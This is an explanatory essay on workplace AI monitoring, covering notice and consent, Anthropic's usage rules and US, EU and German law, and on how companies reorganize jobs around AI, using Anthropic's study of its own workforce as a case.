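A better experiment would use four groups of employees. Leaders would order two groups to use AI and offer it to the other two. In each pair, the company would record each person's use in one group and only a group total in the other, and tell everyone which it was doing. If the company kept only totals and people ordered to use AI still felt more watched than people offered it, the push would be responsible. To detect a rise from 30 to 40 percent in the share who feel watched, each group would need about 360 people, or more if the company assigned whole branches instead of individuals.

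## Telling workers and giving them a say

An employer that monitors its staff can tell them about it (notice), let them refuse it (consent), let them see and contest their own data (access), or give them or their representatives a share in setting the rules (joint decision). People can easily mistake notice for consent, because an employee who signs a notice seems to have agreed to the monitoring.

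### What each offer adds

Suppose a member of the 12-person document team loses an hour because her scanner breaks, and the supervisor's daily AI report shows a sharp drop in her output.

| What the employer offers | What she can do about the bad hour | What she still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Expect a question and write down when the scanner broke | See what the report shows about her |
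| Consent | Stay out of the report altogether | Change the report for colleagues who stay in it |
| Access | Read the entry and ask for a correction | Stop the supervisor from collecting hourly figures |
| Joint decision | Press, through a representative, for weekly figures | Get her way if most of her colleagues disagree |

Workers can't object to monitoring they don't know about, so the other offers depend on notice. But notice alone may make people feel more watched. *Employee Monitoring and Your New AI Supervisor* (Arnet, 2026) describes how Meta began extensive monitoring of its employees' computer activity in April 2026 to help train AI agents. Meta told staff they could not opt out, and more than 1,500 people signed a petition, according to Law in Action's *They Will Exploit Everything*, a blog post that quotes the Wall Street Journal. Meta later added some limits, such as 30-minute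 breaks from the monitoring. Employees influenced the rules only by protesting after the monitoring had started.

Consent means little if workers could suffer for refusing. Someone who needs the job will sign almost anything on her first day. Even on a friendly team, if 11 people agree to the report and one declines, the supervisor knows who declined and may wonder what she is hiding. Consent means more for an optional tool, such as software that scores a salesperson's calls and shows the results only to her.

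Letting workers see their data matters most when the data contains mistakes. If 2 percent of the document team's hourly entries were wrong, the team would have about two wrong entries a day, or 40 per person over a 250-day year. If workers were told about the tracking but couldn't see their entries, those errors would stay in the record unless the supervisor happened to ask about them.

Correcting entries doesn't help if the problem is that the supervisor looks at hourly figures at all. If employees and managers decide together what to monitor, they can settle that before any data is collected. This also gives employees some of the control that made monitoring seem less invasive in Ravid and colleagues' research. But a joint decision can go against an individual. For example, most of a team might want hourly figures because they expose a colleague who leaves work to everyone else.

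Heil argues that employers must disclose monitoring but that disclosure isn't enough. He wants employees to be able to see and challenge any report that measures them, and he wants employers to tell them beforehand who else can see it and why, and whether it is for learning or scoring. But an employer could do all of this without asking employees whether they want the report or what should be in it.

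### Anthropic's rules for its customers

Companies that use Claude to monitor staff must follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026). The current version took effect on 12 November, 11 days before the study came out. It has no clause specifically about monitoring employees, so employers have to work out which of the general rules apply.

Anthropic bars customers from using Claude to track someone's movements, online activities or communications "without that person's consent", whether live or by analyzing data they already hold. Customers also may not use Claude to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The tracking rule does not cover aggregated or anonymized analysis, so a Smart Report complies with it more easily when names are turned off.

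Judging someone's performance falls under separate rules for high-risk uses. If Claude recommends how to rate, pay, discipline or dismiss a worker, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before the employer acts. The employer must also tell the worker that it used AI. These requirements don't apply to internal analysis that doesn't include the final recommendation.

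If the supervisor's report ran on Claude, it might not fall under either set of rules. Counting documents and errors arguably isn't tracking anyone's online activities, and a table of figures isn't a recommendation. But if Claude read the team's chat messages to explain a slow hour, the supervisor would need the team's consent. If Claude advised him to give someone a formal warning, he would have to review the advice and, if he followed it, tell that person that AI had produced it.

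Anthropic's researchers describe the rule differently. In Heil's paraphrase, they say the policy requires employers to disclose monitoring, and that the monitoring they heard about appeared to comply and did not always involve Claude. Disclosing monitoring is easier than getting consent for it, unless Anthropic believes that employees who keep working after a notice have consented, which it may. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, an older Anthropic support article, bars customers from using agents to monitor people's online activities "without notification or consent", which suggests that notice can be enough.

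It is hard to see how Anthropic could know that the monitoring complied. It looks for misuse of Claude and can suspend customers who break the rules, but a request for each team member's error rate looks the same whether or not the team knows about it. The researchers could have asked the supervisor, but he might have been mistaken about what his staff understood. They interviewed only one person at most companies and, having promised anonymity, could not easily check his answer with his team.

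Anthropic's policy did not apply where the monitoring used another company's AI. The interviews almost certainly took place before the policy's current version took effect, though the older wording quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* also required consent for tracking people's communications. "Appeared to comply" probably means that the interviewees told the researchers nothing that suggested a breach.

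### The law in the United States

No general federal law requires private employers to tell their staff about monitoring, so the rules depend on the state. New York's law (New York State Senate, *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required*) covers private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use. They must give new hires written notice, get them to acknowledge it, and post it where staff can easily see it. The maximum fine is $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each one after that. Connecticut and Delaware also require advance written notice, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts Employee Monitoring Notification Law*.

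The New York law requires employers to give employees notice that their calls, email and internet use "may be subject to monitoring at any and all times". Employees don't learn from this notice who might look, how often or why, so it comes close to recreating Bentham's prison. A company can post the same notice whether it opens an employee's email once in ten years or scores every message.

A 2023 New York State Senate bill that did not become law would have limited the monitoring itself. It would have required employers to choose the least invasive tool that could reasonably do the job, use it on as few workers as possible and collect as little data as necessary.

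California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a broad bill on automated management in October 2025. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements", HR Dive reports. The bill would have made employers disclose even software for basic scheduling, according to *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, an analysis by the law firm Fisher Phillips.

On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed a new version, Senate Bill 947, and three other laws, which Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarizes:

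- Under Senate Bill 947, employers may not rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If they rely mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the decision using other relevant information.
- Under Senate Bill 951, employers that already have to give advance notice of mass layoffs must add information about AI when it is a substantial cause of the job losses.
- Assembly Bill 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system.
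- Assembly Bill 1331 generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

Senate Bill 947 also lets workers find out whether their employer used AI to discipline or fire them and ask to review the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). New California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so employers probably have until at least January 2027 to comply.

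The law could affect a lot of decisions. In a recent survey, a quarter of American managers said they used AI "often or always" when deciding on layoffs. But workers who are never disciplined gain little from the law. A California supervisor could still read a daily AI report and question people about slow hours, and this law wouldn't require the supervisor to show them the figures.

In the United States, whether workers and employers make decisions jointly mostly depends on unions. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees collective bargaining, ruled in 1997 that an employer had to bargain over installing hidden cameras. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to a union.

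### The law in the European Union

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, employers must tell employees what personal data they collect, why, who receives it and how long they will keep it. Employees can get a copy of their data and have mistakes corrected. Employers generally may not let software alone make decisions that seriously affect someone, such as dismissal. Where an exception allows it, the employee can usually demand that a person review the decision. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

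Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, considers that unlikely when an employer asks an employee for it. Employers therefore usually need another legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the employee's interests. A signed consent form that might satisfy Anthropic's tracking rule could be invalid in the EU.

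Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude software that works only from written text. The customer-service agent in Anthropic's study scored transcripts, so it could probably have judged whether an employee seemed irritated without breaking the ban. Software that detected irritation in the employee's voice would break it. Anthropic's own ban on inferring emotions isn't limited to biometric data.

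The EU's AI Act classes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. Employers that use such a system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform the affected workers and their representatives before they start using it. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but the GDPR already requires employers to tell employees about the data they collect.

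EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to adopt extra protections for people who find work through digital platforms. These national rules must require platforms to explain their automated monitoring and have people review important decisions.

### The 12-person team in New York and Germany

The GDPR largely leaves it to national law whether employers must make decisions jointly with workers, and Germany's rules are among the strongest. Employees can elect a works council, a body that represents them, in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology designed to monitor behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with a neutral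 chair decides.

The table applies these rules to the supervisor's daily report, assuming that the German workplace has a works council.

| | New York | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Daily figures for each person | Allowed | Allowed only with the council's agreement or a board's decision, and hourly detail may be unlawful even then |
| Telling the team | Required if the report draws on phone, email or internet use | Required |
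| Individual consent | Not required | Not required, and rarely a valid basis |
| Letting people see and correct their data | Not required | Required on request |
| Dismissal by software alone | No general ban | Generally forbidden |
| Inferring emotions from voices | No general ban | Forbidden |

The New York employer might not have to tell the team anything new. If the document software runs in a web browser, recording what people do in it probably counts as monitoring internet use, but the general notice they signed when they joined would cover that, even if nobody had an AI report in mind then. If the software runs only on the company's own computers, the law may not apply. Other laws would still limit how the supervisor used the report. For example, he could not use it to spy on union organizing, and a company in New York City that let automated scores largely decide promotions would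 need a yearly bias audit.

In Germany, the works council could go to court to stop a report that the supervisor had started on his own. Even if the council agreed to the report, it might still be unlawful. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court rejected an insurance company's system that continuously recorded and analysed employees' individual work steps throughout their working time, although a conciliation board had approved it. The court considered the system a serious intrusion that the employer's interests did not justify. A report with figures for every hour comes close to this kind of continuous monitoring.

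German courts allow some detailed monitoring. In 2023 an administrative court in Hanover let Amazon keep collecting up-to-the-minute performance data on warehouse workers, partly because the company used the data to move people where it needed them. The supervisor would struggle to make the same argument, since he reads his report the next morning, when it is too late to move anyone.

Under a safer agreement, the manager might get weekly figures, each employee could check their own first, and the figures would be deleted after three months. Without a works council, the team would still have its rights under the GDPR but no veto. Many small German companies have no council, because employees have to set one up themselves.

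### Employers' objections

Xinhua reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed Senate Bills 947 and 951 because of the cost of compliance and the potential penalties. Giving workers notice and access to their data need not cost much. Explaining the report to 12 people in a half-hour meeting takes six hours of staff time. If each person asked for their data four times a year and each request took an hour to answer, the requests would take 48 hours a year. The company could avoid nearly all of that work by letting people open their own figures.

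Making decisions jointly with workers takes longer. Negotiations can take months, and by then the company may want a different AI model. One solution is to negotiate rules for a purpose rather than a product. For example, an agreement that supervisors may see weekly error rates but not individual messages can still apply after the company changes software.

Newsom objected to the earlier California bill partly over the relevance of its notices. An employee who gets a notice for every calendar and scheduling tool will soon stop reading them. A better rule would require notice when information about an identifiable person reaches someone who can judge or punish her.

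Employers also worry that openness will help thieves and hackers. A bank can tell its employees that it checks transfers for fraud, and promise not to use those checks to measure how fast staff work, while keeping secret exactly which transfers will set off an alert. New York's law exempts some monitoring done solely to maintain or protect computer systems, as long as it doesn't target an individual. German law allows employers to investigate a particular employee if they have documented grounds to suspect a crime and the investigation is proportionate.

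The hardest objection is that people game measures they know about, as they did at the medical-device company. Keeping the measures secret doesn't help much, because employees soon work out what earns praise or a reprimand. Checking the work itself is more reliable, and the employer can announce the checks without revealing which documents it will choose. If someone skips a required step in 10 percent of documents, a random check of 30 documents has about a 96 percent chance of catching at least one.

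Employees know which measures would penalize careful work. Salomons could have warned the company that a productivity score based on mouse movement would penalize people for reading. But employees who help choose a measure may favour one that is easy to meet, so an employer has reason to want a say too.

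## Moving jobs toward tasks AI cannot yet do

The approach quoted in Cawley's headline changes the job itself, whereas rules on monitoring limit how an employer watches it. The company gives AI the tasks that AI does well enough and has the employee spend the freed time on bottleneck tasks, which AI can't yet do well and which hold up the faster work around them.

The clearest case in Anthropic's interviews is the project manager at a construction firm. Huxiu describes how the manager used to phone every building site each morning, collect news of progress and turn it into a daily report for clients. AI agents now do this, and the manager talks with clients about the more important problems on their projects. The change takes four steps:

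1. Divide the job into tasks. The manager's job included phoning sites, writing reports and dealing with clients.
2. Find the tasks AI does well enough. Collecting and summarizing progress is routine, and a wrong figure is fairly easy to trace.
3. Hand those tasks over, and decide who checks the results.
4. Give the freed time to work that was short of it, in this case talking with clients.

Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, an interactive model of the American economy in 2030, also treats jobs as bundles of tasks. It sorts a nurse's tasks by whether AI leaves them unchanged, helps with them, automates them or creates them. The new tasks, which include checking what the AI did, are easy to forget when planning.

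The second step is hard because whether AI does a task "well enough" depends on how much work it takes to check the result. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to hand over work that was dull, self-contained or easy to verify. One said that Claude was amazing wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

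Suppose an employee takes an hour to write a report by hand. With AI, she spends five minutes giving instructions and ten checking the result, but one report in five is so bad that she has to write it herself. Her average is then 27 minutes, a saving of more than half. The saving disappears if three reports in four fail, and it can disappear at a much lower failure rate if she misses errors that a client then finds.

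The fourth step matters because speeding up one task does little for a process held up by another. For example, a software feature might take 20 days: six to decide on and design, ten to program and four to test. If AI cuts programming to one day, the feature still takes 11 days, so programming ten times faster makes the company less than twice as fast. A better programming tool could then save at most one more day, while moving the programmer's freed time to design and testing could save several.

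### A 40-hour week

In this invented example, an account manager works 40 hours a week. AI takes over tasks that used to take 24 of those hours, but checking its output takes 10 hours.

| | Hours before AI | Hours after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI takes over | 24 | 0 |
| Checking AI output | 0 | 10 |
| Tasks she keeps | 16 | 16 |
| Time to reassign | 0 | 14 |

One of her company's options is to shift her job so that she spends the 14 hours visiting clients she never had time for.

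If the employer wants to cut jobs, the old work now takes 26 hours a week per person, so 65 people could do what 100 did before. A manager who forgets to include time for checking will count 24 free hours per person instead of 14 and conclude that 40 people are enough. Those 40 would have 2,600 hours of work a week and only 1,600 hours to do it in.

The company could also add AI to her job and change nothing else. Most companies are roughly at this stage, according to executives who told Peck they hadn't worked out what to do after handing out the tools. She might then spend the 14 hours on more of the same reports, on colleagues' seven-page AI documents or on walking the dog.

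The company could instead widen her role. Some firms in the study merged the work of product managers, designers, developers and testers into one job. Huxiu presents this as a separate practice from moving people to neglected work. Someone in a merged role may spend all day directing AI in design, programming and testing without touching a bottleneck task, but the company still gains because it avoids handovers. If a feature used to wait two days at each of the three handovers between four specialists, having one person do everything saves six days.

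Merging the developer and tester roles also removes a safeguard, because a developer testing her own product is likely to miss the same mistakes again that a separate tester would look for. Companies that merge these jobs would be wise to have a second person test anything that could do serious damage.

### Value and organizational change

Anthropic's researchers charted use cases by value and by how much the organization had changed, basing both ratings on interviewees' accounts. The Liberty Times notes that the study's estimates of benefit rely mainly on such accounts, without controlled tests.

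According to AI Founders, the study covers nearly 300 uses. Those at the top of the chart came with new roles, rebuilt approval processes, or whole departments that companies had shrunk or redesigned around the model. Helpers for making presentations and tools for quick questions about data were near the bottom. People easily forgot these tools, which fitted into the working day without anyone having to change what they did.

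A plausible reason is that an individual has no authority to change how work gets done, as an operations director in hotel services said in an interview. An employee with a Claude account can write her part of a report faster, but she can't abolish the meeting where five people approve it. The equipment manufacturer that dropped its ten-language interface for lack of support staff had a similar problem.

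These cases make it believable that reorganizing adds value. The chart can't show how much, because managers don't choose at random which uses to reorganize around. Suppose reorganizing adds nothing, and a group of companies has 100 uses of AI, 20 of them valuable. Managers reorganize around 15 of the valuable uses and five of the others.

| | Valuable | Not valuable | Share valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
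| Reorganized | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Left as it was | 5 | 75 | 6% |

The pattern would look very strong, but it would come entirely from managers' skill at spotting what was worth the trouble. Size could have a similar effect, because an AI system that handles every customer order will force more change than a slide-making tool and will also be worth more if it works.

Some cases don't fit this pattern. The law firm's conflict-checking agent changed who did what by moving complicated cases from lawyers to other staff, and the firm shelved the agent. The consultancy engineers who no longer had to check technical standards were pleased with the gain, though it seems to have needed little reorganizing.

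A company with many branches could test the idea properly by giving every branch the same AI tool, redesigning jobs around it in a randomly chosen half, and comparing sales or error rates a year later. The medical-device company that changed its query target branch by branch came close to this design, but it varied the target rather than the jobs.

### Why checking piles up

The most common obstacle in the study was having too much AI output to review, mostly because AI can write a 20-page analysis in minutes, but the person who has to approve it reads no faster than before. Suppose a reviewer can check 20 documents a day and her team writes 15. If AI triples the team's output to 45, the backlog grows by 25 a day and reaches 500 after four working weeks.

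Hiring another reviewer is slow because checking the work well takes expertise. An engineer in Anthropic's 2025 interviews described a solution from Claude as "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort a talented junior might propose. Only someone with experience would have seen the problem. Letting the work through unchecked is worse, and one executive in the new study said a mediocre engineer with AI is a public menace.

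AI Founders argues that a better model will lengthen the review queue because it produces more. That is true if reviewers keep reading everything, but they can read less if the model makes fewer mistakes. Someone has to check every document if one in five contains a serious error, but a company could check a sample if only one in 5,000 does, at least where a single error isn't disastrous. The queue gets longer when output grows faster than reviewers can reduce the share they check.

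Either way, the site's advice holds that employers should decide who will check what, how much of it and to what standard before they switch on the tool. In the invented week, this means budgeting the ten hours of checking as part of the account manager's job, because fitting them in around a full schedule would have her working 50 hours.

### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce shows what happens to jobs when a company uses AI agents for nearly everything. The agents' total hours passed the employees' in March and were six times as high by August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*.

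Agents spent 80 percent of their session time waiting for a human. If the six-to-one figure includes this waiting, agents were active for only about 1.2 hours for each hour an employee worked. The ratio is also a poor measure of how much agents achieve, because a company can start more of them whenever it likes.

Output is better evidence. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. They also followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people took up new tools, which rules out the explanation that the keenest users were simply more productive all along. These findings don't show that all the extra output was useful, since a programmer can split one change into five pieces of code.

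Managing the agents has become a large task in itself. The researchers call it "meta-work", and it includes writing instructions for groups of agents and building tools to track them. It rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. The software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) writes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that it reached 29 percent in infrastructure teams. These are shares of sessions, so they don't show what fraction of the working week meta-work takes.

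Hochstein also lists how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, so engineers clearly don't read everything their agents write. Nor should they, because much of what an agent writes while working is useless once the task is finished. The hard part is knowing which pages matter, and agents are bad at helping with this. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as if they were bleeding.

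Hochstein connects this to cognitive systems engineering, a field that has studied automation since the early 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes people's work and doesn't simply reduce it. The median Anthropic employee now spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier. The company's growth explains some of that, but meetings also rose 16 percent for technical staff who don't manage anyone.

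Anthropic has also moved employees toward tasks AI cannot yet do. In the spring of 2026, a team that wrote short texts for its website began using AI to write them, then switched to writing prompts for Claude and tests of how well it performs. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. The company says it tries to identify jobs at risk and find other positions for the people in them.

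It has been less welcoming to beginners. Juniors fell to 9 percent of technical hires, and their share of all technical staff fell from 21 percent in early 2025 to 14 percent. Because Anthropic was growing quickly, the number of juniors may have fallen by less than their share, or not at all. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work alone, which beginners have had little chance to show.

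Few employers can copy all of this. Anthropic had more than 3,500 employees by October and was creating jobs fast enough to move people easily. A construction firm with a fixed number of projects may have nowhere to put a manager whose tasks have disappeared. Anthropic's staff also build the product they use, so a copywriter can become a prompt writer much more easily there than at a law firm.

### How long does "yet" last?

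This approach depends on there being work that AI can't do. In October 2025 Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent at the time produced work judged at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5 percent of the projects, but newer models have scored much higher. An employer who moved staff to freelance-style work in 2025 because AI couldn't do it would find that AI can now do some of that work.

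Jobs may change more slowly than the index suggests. A freelance project has a brief and a finished product, while a construction manager spends much of a conversation with a client working out what the client wants. And a company whose AI succeeds on only some projects doesn't know in advance which ones, so somebody has to check all of them.

Still, the tasks people keep for themselves have changed before. Anthropic's engineers told the company in 2025 that they kept high-level design and matters of taste for themselves, but many called the boundary a "moving target". Over the previous six months, design and planning had grown from 1 to 10 percent of the tasks they used the company's programming tool for. In the 2026 interviews, a chief technology officer still said that deciding which features matter depends on human taste. He may be right for now, but the rapid growth in design and planning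 is a reason for caution about building a career around taste.

The usual reply is that new bottlenecks replace old ones. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a version of this argument. If AI does 90 percent of a job, he argued, the other 10 percent "kind of expands to be 100%" of what people do, and they become about ten times as productive.

This works only if the automated part takes none of the person's time. If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work did, each unit of output needs 19 percent of the original hours, and productivity rises about fivefold. In the account manager's week, where checking is much slower, productivity rises by only 54 percent. Customers also have to want the extra output. An engineering firm needs all its engineers if its clients want ten times as many bridges, but far fewer if they want the same number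 as before.

Amodei made that argument in May. In June he argued that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the interview study, wrote that he didn't yet see a significant effect on the American labour market, where unemployment stood at 4.2 percent that month. These views are partly compatible, because the remaining tasks can absorb people's time for years and then stop doing so if AI learns them faster than companies find new ones. Similarly, in Anthropic's economic scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range until growth passes about twice its normal rate, but in the fastest scenarios knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer.

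The account manager's job will probably have to change again as AI learns to do her new tasks. Suppose that a year later AI takes over eight of her 14 reassigned hours, and she spends three hours checking that work. She then has five hours to fill, and checking takes 13 hours in total, about a third of her week. A company that treats reorganizing as a single project will be out of date by then. An employee benefits more from a promise that the company will keep finding her a place than from any particular new task.

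### Juniors and heavier days

Hochstein calls Anthropic's decline in junior hiring "both unsurprising and depressing", because an industry that stops hiring junior engineers eventually runs out of senior ones. A law firm in the interview study had run into this problem because Claude could write first drafts of some legal documents, so junior lawyers no longer had to. But a lawyer who has never written such a draft may not know whether the AI has done it well. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers review and correct the AI's drafts together.

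This keeps part of the old training, since juniors have always learned from seeing a senior lawyer correct a draft. But they also used to learn by writing the draft, including by deciding what to leave out, and a fluent AI draft hides those decisions. The firm could ask juniors to write an occasional document from scratch before they look at the AI's version. This would take a few hours and show both lawyers what the junior still can't do.

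The harder problem is who pays for training. A junior lawyer's drafts used to cover some of the cost of training her. If AI writes them for a few dollars, training becomes almost entirely an expense, and she can take what she has learned to a rival. Each firm would then rather hire experienced lawyers trained elsewhere, but if every firm does this, no new lawyers get trained. Joint review also takes up senior lawyers' time, which the growing volume of AI output has already made scarce.

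Moving people to harder tasks can also make their days more tiring. Phoning building sites is dull, but it lets a manager recover between difficult conversations. Without those calls, the manager would spend the same eight hours entirely on upset clients and decisions that AI couldn't make. Anthropic's own staff felt some of this strain, and one spoke of an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

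Employers can reorganize jobs without increasing the workload. An employer could give the account manager ten of her 14 hours for client visits and let her keep the other four. She would probably be more willing to point out the next task that AI could take over. But the study's interviewees almost never described extra rest as a benefit of AI, so companies seem to have been filling the time with more work.

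### Would people feel less watched?

People in reorganized jobs will probably feel less watched than the document reviewers did. The reviewers had a speed target, and every finished case counted towards it, but conversations per hour would not be a sensible way to rate the construction manager. The new work also gives the manager a reason to believe the company wants to keep someone in the job, so a question about a slow morning is less frightening.

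The study offers little evidence on whether moving jobs toward tasks AI cannot yet do makes workers feel less watched. It links fear of surveillance to top-down automation, but no employee in the reorganized workplaces that Huxiu and AI Founders describe says whether they felt watched. The reviewers' work was easy to count, and they might have felt just as watched after a reorganization if their work was still counted.

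Reorganizing jobs also differs less from top-down automation than you would expect from the names. As the hotel director pointed out, merging four roles or abolishing an approval takes authority, so reorganizing usually comes from the top too. An employee who is told she is now also a designer and a tester has had no more say in the change than a reviewer who is given a new tool.

Some kinds of reorganizing could make people feel more watched. When the construction manager phoned the sites, a foreman could explain a delay to someone who knew him. If the foreman now reports to an agent, his explanation may become an entry that others can search. When roles are merged, a failed product is linked to one person instead of four. At Anthropic, which has reorganized around agents more than almost any other company, the researchers found that work done in unrecorded meetings and direct messages is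 "invisible, confusing, and discouraged". That pushes more work into records that a manager can read.

Anthropic could begin to answer the question with the 66 interviews it already has, by counting how often people in each kind of workplace brought up surveillance without being asked. A company about to redesign its jobs could get better evidence by asking employees, before the change and again six months later, whether they feel watched, and keeping its monitoring the same in between.
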